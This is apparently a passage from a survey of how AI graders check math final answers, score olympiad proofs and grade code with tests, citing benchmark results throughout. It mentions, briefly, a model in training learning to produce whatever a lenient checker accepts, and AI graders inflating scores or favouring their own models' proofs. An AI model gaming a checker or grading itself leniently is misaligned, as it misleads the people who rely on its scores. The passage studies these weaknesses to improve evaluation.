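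Accepting answers that nearly match the reference string would not help, because a one-character difference can make an answer wrong. If the reference is (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞), the answer (−∞, −4) ∪ [−4, ∞) differs by one bracket but is wrong because it includes −4.

Some benchmarks avoid the difficulty by choosing problems whose answers a program can compare easily. Luong and colleagues note that FrontierMath accepts only numbers and objects that SymPy, a symbolic algebra library, can represent. This makes checking more reliable, but it leaves out problems whose natural answer is a description or a condition.

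In the other case, the right verdict depends on the question. In *AutoVerifier*, Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026) ask whether 1 + 3.14 matches 1 + π. It doesn't if the question requires an exact value, but it can be acceptable in an applied problem that calls for a rounded value of π. The two numbers differ by about 0.04%, so a program with a tolerance of 0.01% always rejects the response and one with a tolerance of 0.1% always accepts it. Neither program uses the question, so each is wrong in one of the two situations.

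A language model can read the question, but it still has to guess how much precision the author wanted. The most reliable fix is to state the required precision in the question.

### How often rules reject correct answers

Rule-based checkers rarely accept an answer that doesn't match the key, and most of their mistakes are rejections of answers that do. Gupta and Joshi summarise their performance on mathematics as precision of at least 0.99 and average recall between 0.86 and 0.93. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the source of these figures, took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets and collected responses from several models. GPT-4o judged whether each final answer matched the reference. Two people also labelled 1,000 examples, including some from general science, and their agreement with GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.93.

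The table gives the recall of three popular checkers on responses from one of the stronger models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

| Checker | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Mathematics average | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

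VERL does the worst of the three on mathematics because it mostly compares strings, while the other two can interpret LaTeX. All three do worst on Skywork-OR1, the hardest mathematics dataset, and they reject a large share of the correct answers in general science. They also accept a smaller share of the correct answers from stronger models, which solve more of the problems with complicated answers.

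Differences like these can change a benchmark score. A model that correctly answers 80% of the Skywork-OR1 problems would score about 62% when graded with VERL and 70% with Math-Verify.

Recognising some of the rejected answers as correct takes only a little mathematics. In one, the reference gives the number of ways to choose 4 things from n as a single symbol, and the response writes it out as n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. In another, the reference gives an angle as π/4 and the response gives it as 45°.

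Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report a much larger figure in *TinyV*. They had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each of more than 250,000 problems four times. A rule-based checker called Prime Verifier rejected about 226,000 of the responses that had a boxed answer. Two language models then reviewed the rejections, and both judged the response correct in 87,000 cases, or 38.5%. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake.

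Of the responses the checker rejected, 38.5% were correct, although the paper's abstract can give the impression that the checker rejects 38.5% of correct responses. Four responses to each of 250,000 problems make about a million. If the other 774,000 or so were all accepted and correct, the checker rejected 87,000 of about 861,000 correct responses, or one in ten. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, since some of the 774,000 had no boxed answer, but it is close to what Huang and colleagues found.

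The 38.5% figure is still useful for deciding what to do with rejected responses. If more than a third of them are correct, they are worth checking again.

### Full stops, spaces and settings

Xin tested which forms of an answer cause the rejections. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, had reported that one checker accepted only about 94% of reference answers when it compared each with itself, and blamed LaTeX parsing. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a space or a full stop. Any rejection of such a rewrite is a false negative, so nobody has to judge the individual cases.

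Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two were the same library, Math-Verify, with different settings. These percentages are not directly comparable, because Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it is meant to handle. The middle column below gives each checker's acceptance rate on the same 31,266 rewrites, recalculated from Xin's counts. The last column leaves out the 2,000 reference answers that Xin created to cover rare forms such as sets and intervals.

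| Checker | Accepted, of rewrites it claims to handle | Accepted, of all rewrites | Accepted, of rewrites it claims to handle, without made-up answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math string rules | 95.2% | 87% | 87.8% |
| String, number, then algebra | 87.3% | 87% | 88.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 80% | 84.1% |
| Math-Verify, plain setting | 53.8% | 42% | 57.5% |

On the same rewrites, the two best checkers score about the same. The string rules had looked better because their score left out rewrites with sets and unreduced fractions, all of which they reject. The gap between the two Math-Verify settings remains large in every column, so a published score means little unless the researchers also report the checker's settings.

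The checker that compares answers as strings, then as numbers, then algebraically never rejected a correct rewrite. Its only failures were crashes, which happened on 12.7% of the rewrites. A crash is easier to deal with than a wrong rejection, because the user knows that the answer still needs checking.

Xin concludes that spaces and punctuation are the main problem, since they caused 93% of the failures in Math-Verify's LaTeX setting. That share depends heavily on the choice of rewrites, half of which changed only spacing or punctuation. The setting rejected 37.2% of those rewrites and nearly the same share, 37.5%, of the rewrites involving sets. In the real responses that Xu and colleagues studied, the most common cause of false negatives was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then by differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.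 Cleaning up punctuation is easy enough to be worth doing, but many false negatives would remain.

### Using a language model to compare answers

Luong and colleagues built Google DeepMind's AnswerAutoGrader, which grades final answers, on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They tested it on 800 responses to olympiad problems by Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. Human experts had also marked these responses.

| | AI grader: wrong | AI grader: correct |
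|---|---|---|
| Experts: wrong (275) | 274 | 1 |
| Experts: correct (525) | 8 | 517 |

The grader accepted one of 275 wrong answers and rejected eight of 525 correct ones. Its precision is 99.8%, its recall is 98.5%, and it agrees with the experts on 98.9% of the responses, for a kappa of about 0.98. The errors partly cancel in a benchmark score, which would be 64.8% using the grader's labels and 65.6% using the experts' labels.

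The test was fairly favourable to the grader. The researchers had chosen and reworded the problems so that each had a clear short answer, and one of the two models that wrote the responses was also used as the grader. There was only one false positive, so the estimate is imprecise, and the true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 2%. Even so, the result is strong evidence that a capable model can compare answers with a key almost as well as an expert when the key is right.

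Gupta and Joshi cite another model-based checker that did much worse. On 500 problems from MATH, it accepted 33.6% of wrong responses and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong responses and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. AnswerAutoGrader's low error rates therefore apply only to the model, prompt and problems used in its test, and a different checker needs to be tested separately.

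### Rechecking what the rules reject

Since rules rarely accept a wrong answer, a natural combination is to keep their acceptances and send only their rejections to a language model. The combined recall is then

R + (1 − R) × r

where R is the recall of the rules and r is the model's recall on the correct answers that the rules rejected. On Skywork-OR1, Math-Verify has a recall of 0.877. A small model trained for checking answers recovered 84% of the correct answers that Math-Verify had rejected, so the formula gives 0.877 + 0.123 × 0.84 = 0.98. Huang and colleagues measured 0.976 for the combination, with a precision of 0.98.

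Running the rules first also avoids a weak model's mistakes on easy cases. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which has no special training for checking, had a recall of 0.78 on MATH when it checked every answer itself, because it tends to overthink simple comparisons. When Math-Verify accepted the easy answers first, the combined recall was 0.976.

But the combined system accepts any answer that either part accepts, so it includes all of the model's false positives. When Huang and colleagues submitted empty answers or single symbols, such as an opening brace, the same small model accepted 23.6% of them. Math-Verify would reject these answers, but the combined system would then pass them to the small model. This is especially risky in training, where the model being trained can learn to produce whatever the checker accepts.

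TinyV, the checker that Xu and colleagues built, works in this way. The 1.5-billion-parameter model receives the question, the reference and the extracted answer, and returns "True" or "False" without explaining its reasoning. The researchers trained it on 159,000 examples, half with correct answers and half with wrong ones. Some were real rejections by Prime Verifier, and others were new variants of correct answers, written by a larger model. Because TinyV checks only the rejections and gives one-word verdicts, it added just 6% overhead to training. A version that reasoned first was too slow to be practical.

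As Gupta and Joshi point out, the paper doesn't report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers. This matters because the rules already reject those answers, so TinyV can only add false positives. Some of its training examples also treat numerical approximations as equivalent to the reference, so it may accept 1 + 3.14 even when the question asks for an exact value.

### Learning new rules from mistakes

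AutoVerifier tries to improve rule-based checking by adding rules for the kinds of mistakes a checker keeps making. Zhao and colleagues ran their checker on 5,000 labelled examples and grouped similar errors together. For each recurring group, GPT-5.5 drafted a "rule card", which describes when the rule applies, how to compare the answers and when to abstain. The card also lists examples the rule should settle and similar-looking ones it must not get wrong.

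One card covers missing units. For example, if a question requires a torque in newton metres and the reference is 6.79 Nm, the rule accepts a response of just 6.79 because the question has already fixed the unit. The rule gives no verdict if the response contains several final numbers or a unit that the rule doesn't cover. Another card covers yes-or-no questions. If the reference is "Yes" and a long explanation ends in "No", the rule rejects the response, however convincing the explanation is.

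Before adopting a rule, the system runs it on all 5,000 examples and discards it if it causes any new errors. Rules that need no judgement become short programs, and the rest become instructions in the prompt of GPT-5.4-Mini. The model decides a case only when all the programs abstain. Unlike the rules that run before TinyV, these programs can permanently reject an answer.

The researchers then froze the system and tested it on four answer-checking benchmarks. Average accuracy was 65.8% for Math-Verify, 91.3% for GPT-5.4-Mini with the improved prompt, and 93.1% for the same model with the new programs added. Math-Verify scored low because the material was much harder than the mathematics datasets above, and included scientific questions and answers in many formats. The programs decided 32% of the cases and matched the benchmark's label every time, correcting 149 of the model's errors.

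AutoVerifier's lead over the best earlier checker was between 0.10 and 0.53 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, although the paper says it beats earlier checkers "by a large margin". The researchers looked at 80 of the remaining disagreements with the labels and found that 53 involved doubtful labels or ambiguous questions, so correcting the labels could easily erase a lead of half a point. The more useful advantage is that people can read the rules. Someone who disagrees with the card on missing units can edit it, whereas changing how TinyV treats units would require retraining it.

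### Right answers from invalid reasoning

Even a perfect answer checker would accept a right answer that rests on invalid reasoning, such as o3's g(x) = 5x. Such cases do not lower the high precision reported for rule-based checkers, because Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the final answers matched, so a lucky guess counted as correct. In an invented example, a model properly solves 40 of 100 problems and reaches the right answer to another 15 by guessing or through flawed steps. A checker that accepts exactly these 55 has a precision of 1 for right answers but only 0.73 for valid reasoning, since 15 of the 55 are then false positives.

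Published scores do not show what share of right answers rest on bad reasoning, but proof scores suggest that it could be substantial on hard problems. In Luong and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 gave the right final answer to 65.6% of olympiad problems. When experts marked its full proofs, it earned 59.0% of the points on an easier set of problems and 20.0% on a harder one. The three sets contain different problems, so part of the drop comes from difficulty, and the comparison cannot measure that share.

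Problem setters can make lucky guesses less likely. In one problem that asked for a formula in terms of n, Luong and colleagues fixed the value of n, which they expected to make the pattern harder to guess. They also reworded problems so that a model could not just recall a published answer. Even with these changes, a flawed argument can still happen to reach the right number, and catching it requires a grader that reads the argument.

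## Scoring proofs with reference solutions and marking schemes

Unlike most final answers, a proof can be partly right. To score a proof from 0 to 7, an AI grader has to find the errors, judge how serious they are, and decide how much credit to give an unfinished argument.

### From checkpoints to a score

Problem 2 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, the source of the marking scheme outlined earlier, shows how this works. It concerns a polynomial P of degree n with real coefficients, no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. For some k smaller than n, every polynomial of degree k that divides P has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that P has a non-real root.

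The reference solution that Ma and colleagues print alongside the scheme supposes that all the roots are real and reaches a contradiction:

1. It is enough to consider k + 1 of the roots, so assume that n = k + 1. (1 point)
2. Leaving out one root of P at a time gives n polynomials of degree k, each with a zero coefficient somewhere. Their first and last coefficients are never zero, which leaves n − 2 positions. There are more polynomials than positions, so two of them have a zero in the same position. (2 points)
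3. These two polynomials have all but one of their roots in common. Comparing their coefficients shows that the polynomial made from the common roots has two zero coefficients in a row. (2 points)
4. A polynomial with two zero coefficients in a row cannot have roots that are all real and all different. For example, x³ − 1 has no x² term and no x term, and it has only one real root. (2 points)

The grader adds up the points for the completed steps and then applies the largest deduction that applies. It deducts 1 point for a minor gap, limits the total to 5 for a flawed proof of step 4, and limits it to 6 for an unjustified reduction in step 1.

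Suppose a response completes the first three steps but doesn't say that the two omitted roots are different, which step 3 needs. It then states the fact in step 4 without proving it. The response earns 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 points and loses 1 for the omission, so it scores 4. Another marker might give 5, treating the omission as harmless because the problem rules out repeated roots. Even a detailed scheme leaves such decisions to the grader, so the prompt asks for an explanation of the points and a list of errors along with the score.

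Contests rarely publish their marking schemes, so Ma and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write one for each problem from the reference solutions. They told the model to reserve at least 4 of the 7 points for the main idea and to list arguments that earn nothing. In one round of testing, two experts rated 36 schemes from 0 to 3, and both gave 35 of them at least a 2.

The experts also noticed recurring faults. Many generated schemes gave points for merely stating a lemma, and most gave partial credit only for steps in the official solution. For one contest problem, the organisers' scheme had based points on the strength of the bound a contestant proved, by any method, but the generated schemes divided the points among the steps of the official proof.

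### Valid proofs by another route

A complete and correct proof deserves 7 points whatever method it uses. Incomplete proofs by unfamiliar methods are harder to score, because a marking scheme based on one solution assigns no points to the steps of another.

In their main grading prompt, Ma and colleagues rank soundness first, then any constraints in the problem, then the marking scheme, and the reference solution last. The grader must match each step of an unfamiliar proof to the checkpoint that serves the same purpose. It may apply a deduction only if the fault occurs in the proof, and may not deduct points for omitting a step that the new method doesn't need.

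Suppose a response to the olympiad problem proves step 4 with Newton's inequalities, a classical result about polynomials whose roots are all real. The scheme gives 2 points for a complete proof using either Rolle's theorem or Descartes' rule of signs. A grader that follows this wording literally may give no points, but under the prompt's rules it should give both because the response has established the same fact.

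Luong and colleagues' prompt for ProofAutoGrader, their Gemini-based proof grader, is stricter about partial credit. The grader can give only 7, 6, 1 or 0 points, and a partial result that the problem's guidelines don't mention generally earns nothing. A half-finished proof by a new method will therefore usually get 0, even though a complete one can get 7.

They describe a geometry proof that a human marker gave 6 points and ProofAutoGrader gave 0. The proof used an approach that the reference and guidelines did not cover, and its key lemma was false as written because it left out the condition that a certain line segment has a fixed slope. With the condition added, the lemma follows at once, and the rest of the proof was complete. ProofAutoGrader gave it 0 because the argument depended on a false lemma. The flaw was real, so the disagreement was only about how serious it was. The reference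 contained no version of the lemma, so it could not settle this.

### What the reference and the scheme each add

To find out which materials help a grader most, Ma and colleagues built ProofBench, a set of 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote a proof for every problem, 435 in all. Five experts with experience of olympiads or the Putnam, a North American undergraduate competition, scored these proofs and a second collection used to test best-of-n selection. They had each problem's reference solution and marking scheme, and could consult an AI-written assessment, which may have brought some of their scores closer to the AI graders'.

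Six models then graded the proofs with different materials. The table gives the mean absolute error, in points, for three of them.

| Grader | Neither | Reference only | Scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |

The marking scheme helped more than the reference solution in every case. The difference was largest for DeepSeek-R1, whose error fell only from 2.84 to 2.74 with a reference solution but to 1.30 with a marking scheme. A reference solution shows how the proof should go, but not whether a proof that stops halfway deserves 1 point or 4.

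Without a reference solution or marking scheme, the graders were too generous, especially to bad proofs. On proofs worth 0 to 2 points, o3 gave 1.7 points too many on average. On proofs worth 5 to 7, it gave 0.8 fewer than it did with both documents, so its scores bunched towards the middle. Without either document, o3 called one proof from the 2022 Putnam essentially correct and gave it 7. With both, it found that a key inequality fails for some values and gave the proof 1. Ma and colleagues read the 20 proofs on which the two sets of scores differed most, and 80% of them were polished write-ups with a fundamental error.

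For five of the six models, the scheme alone gave a lower error than the scheme and reference together. The difference may come from the prompts rather than the reference itself. The prompt for the scheme alone requires the grader to follow it exactly, while the one for both documents allows other methods. When Gemini received both documents with strict instructions, its error fell from 1.34 to 1.23, about halfway to the 1.14 it had with the scheme alone. For o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, the same change cut the error from 1.37 to 1.27, close to its 1.23 with the scheme alone. The remaining differences are smaller than the margins of error, so there is little reason to withhold the reference.

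Strict instructions had the opposite effect on o3, raising its error from 0.96 to 1.10. Ma and colleagues conclude that strong models can apply a scheme flexibly, while weaker ones need firmer rules. But the strict prompt also lowered the average score by 0.3 to 0.4 points for all three models. A simpler explanation is that this helped Gemini and o4-mini, which had been too generous, and hurt o3, which had not. All three also became slightly worse at ranking each problem's proofs. If this holds up, the flexible prompt is better for picking the best proof, even with a weaker grader.

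### Whether the humans' own scheme is needed

The AI graders and the experts used the same scheme for each problem, which favours the AI graders. Point values are partly a convention, so a different scheme for the olympiad problem could reasonably give 3 points for step 2 and 1 for step 3.

Ma and colleagues tested this by giving o3 the reference with a new scheme instead of the one the experts used. Its error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 when Gemini wrote the new scheme from the same prompt, and to 1.20 when o3 wrote it. With only the reference, o3's error was 1.33, so more than half of the improvement from adding a scheme depended on using the same one as the experts. Human authorship cannot explain the difference, because Gemini also wrote the original schemes, although one of the paper's tables labels them as human.

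Better evidence that a scheme helps in its own right comes from Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*. Their grader derives its own scheme from reference solutions, and they compared its scores with those of human judges who had not used that scheme. The system, which runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro, works in five steps:

1. It sorts a collection of reference solutions to the problem into groups that use similar methods.
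2. It finds the group closest to the response.
3. It breaks a reference solution from that group into its main ideas and smaller steps.
4. It divides 7 points among them.
5. It looks for errors in the response, including contradictions with the reference, and awards points under the new scheme.

Two variants set the points differently. One gives more points for ideas that are harder to think of. The other gives points for milestones, intermediate statements that the response may prove in any equivalent form. The researchers tested all of these on olympiad proofs that humans had marked for MathArena, and on 90 proofs of problems from the shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The last row of the table shows the error from giving every proof the average human score.

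| Method | MathArena | IMO shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Closest reference, no scheme | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Derived scheme | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| Derived scheme, weighted by difficulty | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| Derived scheme, based on milestones | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| Average score for every proof | 1.87 | 1.68 |

On MathArena, Gemini had a larger error than this constant guess when it had no marking scheme, with or without a reference solution. Its scores without a reference still had a correlation of 0.66 with the human scores, so it wasn't grading at random. It recognised complete proofs fairly well but almost never gave an incomplete proof less than 3 points, though many incomplete proofs deserved 0. The derived schemes corrected much of this.

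The errors on MathArena are not comparable with those on ProofBench, because Mahdavi and colleagues left out most of the proofs that scored 0 to balance the set. The three versions with schemes also differ fairly little from each other. But adding a scheme improved grading substantially on both sets. Extra computation does not explain the improvement, since averaging several runs of the simpler graders brought no consistent gain.

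In principle, RefGrader also handles alternative proofs better, because it bases the marking scheme on a reference solution that resembles the response, provided the collection includes one. Mahdavi and colleagues took their references from the Art of Problem Solving forum, which has many solutions to well-known contest problems, but a new problem may have only one solution available. When there are enough references, RefGrader can prepare the grouping, analysis and schemes once and reuse them for every response, which keeps the cost down.

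### Inflated scores

An AI grader can be far too generous even with the right marking scheme. In *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025), eleven models attempted each of the six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad four times. Human experts marked the proofs, and most models averaged less than 5% of the 42 available points. Three AI graders then marked the same proofs using a marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a marked proof. The table shows the total scores for five of the models and the average for all eleven.

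| Model that wrote the proofs | Experts | Claude 3.7 | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |
| Average of all eleven | 4.6 | 17.5 | 18.7 | 9.4 |

The paper reports that AI grading inflated scores by a factor of up to 22. That factor comes from o3-mini's own proofs, which it gave 19.5 points and human experts gave 0.9. It looks so extreme partly because the human score is close to zero. The difference of 18.6 points is about 3 per problem. The AI's marks also seriously distorted the ranking, placing QwQ's proofs first among the eleven models, though the experts gave them almost nothing. Petrov and colleagues suspect that QwQ's simple write-ups were easier for the AI grader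 to follow.

They describe o4-mini as much closer to the experts, but it still doubled the average score, giving about 0.8 points too many per proof. Ma and colleagues found nearly the same figure for o4-mini, 0.76, on different proofs and with different schemes. In the same test, o3's average error was almost exactly zero. A grader's generosity therefore seems to depend heavily on the model, and comparing its scores with human marks on a sample of proofs would reveal it before anyone relies on the scores.

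Some graders are more lenient with some models' proofs than with others', so subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not be enough. Petrov and colleagues calculated that o4-mini gave proofs from OpenAI's models 41.3% more points than proofs from other companies' models, after allowing for the human scores. On ProofBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro overrated its own proofs by 1.42 points on average but scored o3's almost correctly, while o3 underrated its own by 0.37. These graders all date from 2025, and newer ones may be less biased, but anyone who uses a grader to compare models should check for this bias separately.

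### What a good grader still gets wrong

Ma and colleagues combined their best settings in ProofGrader, which runs o3 five times on each proof with the reference solution, the marking scheme and the flexible prompt, and takes the median score. The median has a mean absolute error of 0.93, compared with 0.98 for an average single run. About 78% of ProofGrader's scores are within one point of the experts', and the larger errors are split almost evenly between scores that are too high and too low.

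Elaborate procedures didn't improve on this. When Ma and colleagues had o3 decide whether the proof was correct and list its errors before scoring it, o3's grading error rose from 0.96 to 1.07. The same procedure reduced o4-mini's grading error somewhat, to 1.25, but that was still well above the error of a single o3 run.

Some of the scores are too high because a response looks like a good proof. One response to a 2025 problem had the sections and lemmas that the scheme called for, but its central claim was false. Luong and colleagues describe a similar failure by ProofAutoGrader, which missed a basic error in reasoning. The response inferred that b ≥ c from a ≥ b and a ≥ c, which fails when a = 5, b = 3 and c = 4. The human marker gave the proof 0.

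When a grader scores a proof too low, it has often counted a mistake that doesn't matter. DeepSeek-R1 began one response with wrong equations, abandoned them, and then wrote a valid proof. Human markers grade the final argument, but ProofGrader also penalised the false start, and such responses can end up with scores near zero. ProofAutoGrader's prompt sensibly includes an instruction to give full marks to a complete proof, whatever discarded work comes before it. ProofGrader also sometimes penalises one flaw twice, by withholding the points for a step and then deducting more for the same error.

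The error also depends on which model wrote the proofs. On responses from two much smaller models, ProofGrader's mean absolute error was only 0.43. About 70% of those proofs deserved 0, and a hopeless attempt is easier to score than a nearly complete one. A low error on weak models' proofs is therefore little evidence that a grader will score strong models' proofs accurately.

### Choosing one proof and comparing many models

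A grader with an average error of almost a point can still be useful for choosing among proofs. In their best-of-n test, Ma and colleagues had graders choose among 16 proofs by o3 for each problem. ProofGrader's choices averaged 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for a grader that only judged proofs correct or incorrect. Always choosing the proof with the highest expert score would have averaged 4.62.

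ProofGrader achieved 78% of the possible gain over the binary grader. A full tournament, in which o3 compared every pair of proofs, did worse, even though it needed 120 comparisons per problem to ProofGrader's 80 gradings. Perfect selection reached only 4.62 points out of 7, because for many problems none of the 16 proofs was complete.

Comparing models is easier still, which helps explain why ProofAutoGrader's average scores for 14 public models had correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 with those of human experts. On the harder problems, Luong and colleagues also compared the scores of 170 internal Google systems, and the correlation was 0.87. It may be lower because one company's systems vary less in quality, though the researchers didn't test this.

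The most common grading error on single proofs was confusing "incorrect" and "partial". ProofAutoGrader gives these grades 0 and 1 point, so such mistakes hardly affect a model's average. They matter more to someone who wants to know whether a particular attempt made any progress.

The earlier result for o3 comes from IMO-GradingBench, a collection of 1,000 human-marked proofs from the same researchers. o3 was the best model, but without a reference or guidelines it put only 54% of single proofs in the right category. The four categories are about equally common, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind ProofAutoGrader, reached 44.3%, with a mean absolute error of about 2.1 points. Some error is unavoidable because the categories convert to only four scores, but a perfect grader's error would be just 0.27 points.

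Luong and colleagues used human marks for all their main results on proofs. They recommend using ProofAutoGrader alongside human checking whenever the accuracy of individual grades matters.

### Pass or fail with cheaper models

It is often enough to know whether a proof is essentially complete. Grayzel counted a score of 6 or 7 as a pass and tested five models as graders of proofs from IMO-GradingBench, this time with reference solutions. The rubric mentioned in the abstract was only a general description of what deserves 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, and the graders did not see the marking schemes for the individual problems.

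| Grader | Agreement with humans on 200 proofs | Cost of 200 gradings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (default setting) | 84.0% | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | $0.71 |

The sample is too small to rank the first four, and GPT-OSS-120B's figure was the best of four runs, which averaged 85.1%. But the sample is large enough to show that GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are unlikely to be more than five points worse than the expensive models. Grayzel suggests that a reference reduces how much a cheap grader has to work out itself, since Naik and colleagues found that smaller models lagged behind without one. The expensive models did follow the order of the human scores slightly better on this sample, so the result applies more to passing and failing than to partial credit.

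Grayzel then had the three cheap models grade all 1,000 proofs and compared two ways of combining their verdicts. Humans had passed 341 of the proofs. The counts below are calculated from the reported rates.

| Rule for passing a proof | Proofs passed | Wrongly passed | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two of three graders pass it | 418 | 107 | 30 |
| All three graders pass it | 310 | 45 | 76 |

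Requiring unanimity raised precision from 0.744 to 0.855. Even so, 45 of the 310 unanimous passes were wrong, or about one in seven.

Individually, Gemma, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek wrongly passed about 183, 120 and 63 of the 659 proofs that humans had failed. If their errors were unrelated, all three would have wrongly passed only about 3 of the same proofs. In fact, all three passed 45, so they tend to make mistakes on the same proofs. Including Gemma changed the unanimous verdict on just one proof, because it passed nearly everything that the other two both passed.

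The scoring scale explains part of this overlap. Humans had given 32 of the 45 proofs 4 or 5 points, but the graders could choose only 0, 1, 6 or 7. A grader therefore had to give a mostly correct proof with a real gap either 1 or 6, and 6 counts as a pass. The other 13 wrong passes, about 4% of all passes, went to proofs that humans had scored 3 or lower. That 4% may be the more relevant error rate for someone collecting examples of mostly sound reasoning, but someone who needs complete proofs can still expect one pass in seven to be wrong.

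Before grading 600 proofs not used in the earlier analysis, Grayzel predicted that unanimity would give the best overall agreement with humans. It only tied with majority voting, at 87.3%, though its precision was again higher. On ProofBench, unanimity raised precision from 0.79 to 0.89 but accepted only 55 of the 94 correct proofs, compared with 77 for majority voting. The trade-off between precision and recall therefore held on new proofs, but the ranking of the three individual models reversed, with Gemma moving from least to most accurate.

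Grayzel also checked whether the humans might have been wrong in some of the disagreements by having GPT-5.5, a stronger model than any of the graders, re-mark 25 of the 45 disputed passes without seeing the earlier scores. It agreed with the human markers on 15 and with the AI graders on 10. Many of the cases depended on the marking standard, such as whether a response may cite a classical theorem without proving it. Those 10 may be correct proofs that humans marked too harshly, or flawed proofs that misled GPT-5.5 in the same way as the other three AI graders. Another model's opinion is not enough to determine which.

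## Grading code with tests, reference fixes and language models

Graders of code can run the program, which gives them a kind of evidence that graders of proofs lack. A program that fails a sound test is wrong, but passing every test does not show that a program is correct.

### What passing a test proves

Tong and Zhang (2024), in *CodeJudge*, use a small task as an example: put the letters of each word in a sentence into alphabetical order, and leave the words and spaces where they are. This invented program attempts it:

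```python
def anti_shuffle(s):
    return ' '.join(''.join(sorted(word)) for word in s.split())
```

The program splits the sentence into words, sorts the letters of each word, and joins the words with single spaces. Suppose two tests expect "hello" to become "ehllo" and "hello world" to become "ehllo dlorw". The program passes both, but it is wrong when a sentence has two spaces between words. Python's `split()` treats any run of spaces as one gap, so the program returns only one space. Using `split(' ')` instead would fix the bug, and a test with a double space would have caught it.

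Some published tests are much weaker than these. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), Crupi, Tufano and colleagues checked the tests of CoderEval, a benchmark with 230 problems in Java and 230 in Python. An empty function passed the tests for nine of the Java problems. A function that only returned a fixed value, such as 0 or null, passed for another 17 Java problems and one Python problem. The tests also rejected the benchmark's own solutions to 20 Java and 39 Python problems. The researchers dropped all 86 problems. Their checks take very little effort to run, though they catch only the crudest faults.

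Tests can miss many incorrect patches (code changes meant to repair existing software). *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites results for three automatic repair systems on a well-known collection of bugs. Between 51.5% and 62.5% of the patches that passed the tests were correct.

### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, takes its 500 problems from real bug reports and feature requests in open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the project's code, and writes a change. The change must pass all of the problem's tests, which come from the project and which the model does not see. Some of these tests fail on the original code and should pass once the problem is solved, while others check that the change has not broken anything else.

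Three experts reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release, but many faults remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six software engineers examined each of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and that they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow because they required implementation details that a correct solution doesn't need. One task was to add support for Python's type hints to a tool that draws diagrams of code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the description left out. One problem describes a single bug in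 a function that finds modular roots, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems. The auditors chose ones that o3 often failed, where faulty tests are more likely. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500, and the true share may be higher because nobody audited the rest. A model that solved everything except those 82 would score 83.6%, slightly above the 80.9% that OpenAI gives as the best score at the time.

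GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks whose tests the auditors had judged nearly impossible to pass. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter, so its training data evidently contained information about the real fix. The code was correct, and so was the verdict, but narrow tests like this one give an advantage to models that have memorized the original solution.

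### Tests that accept wrong code

The audit provides little evidence about lenient tests. If a problem's tests accept almost anything, o3 will usually pass them, so the problem will not be among the ones it struggled with.

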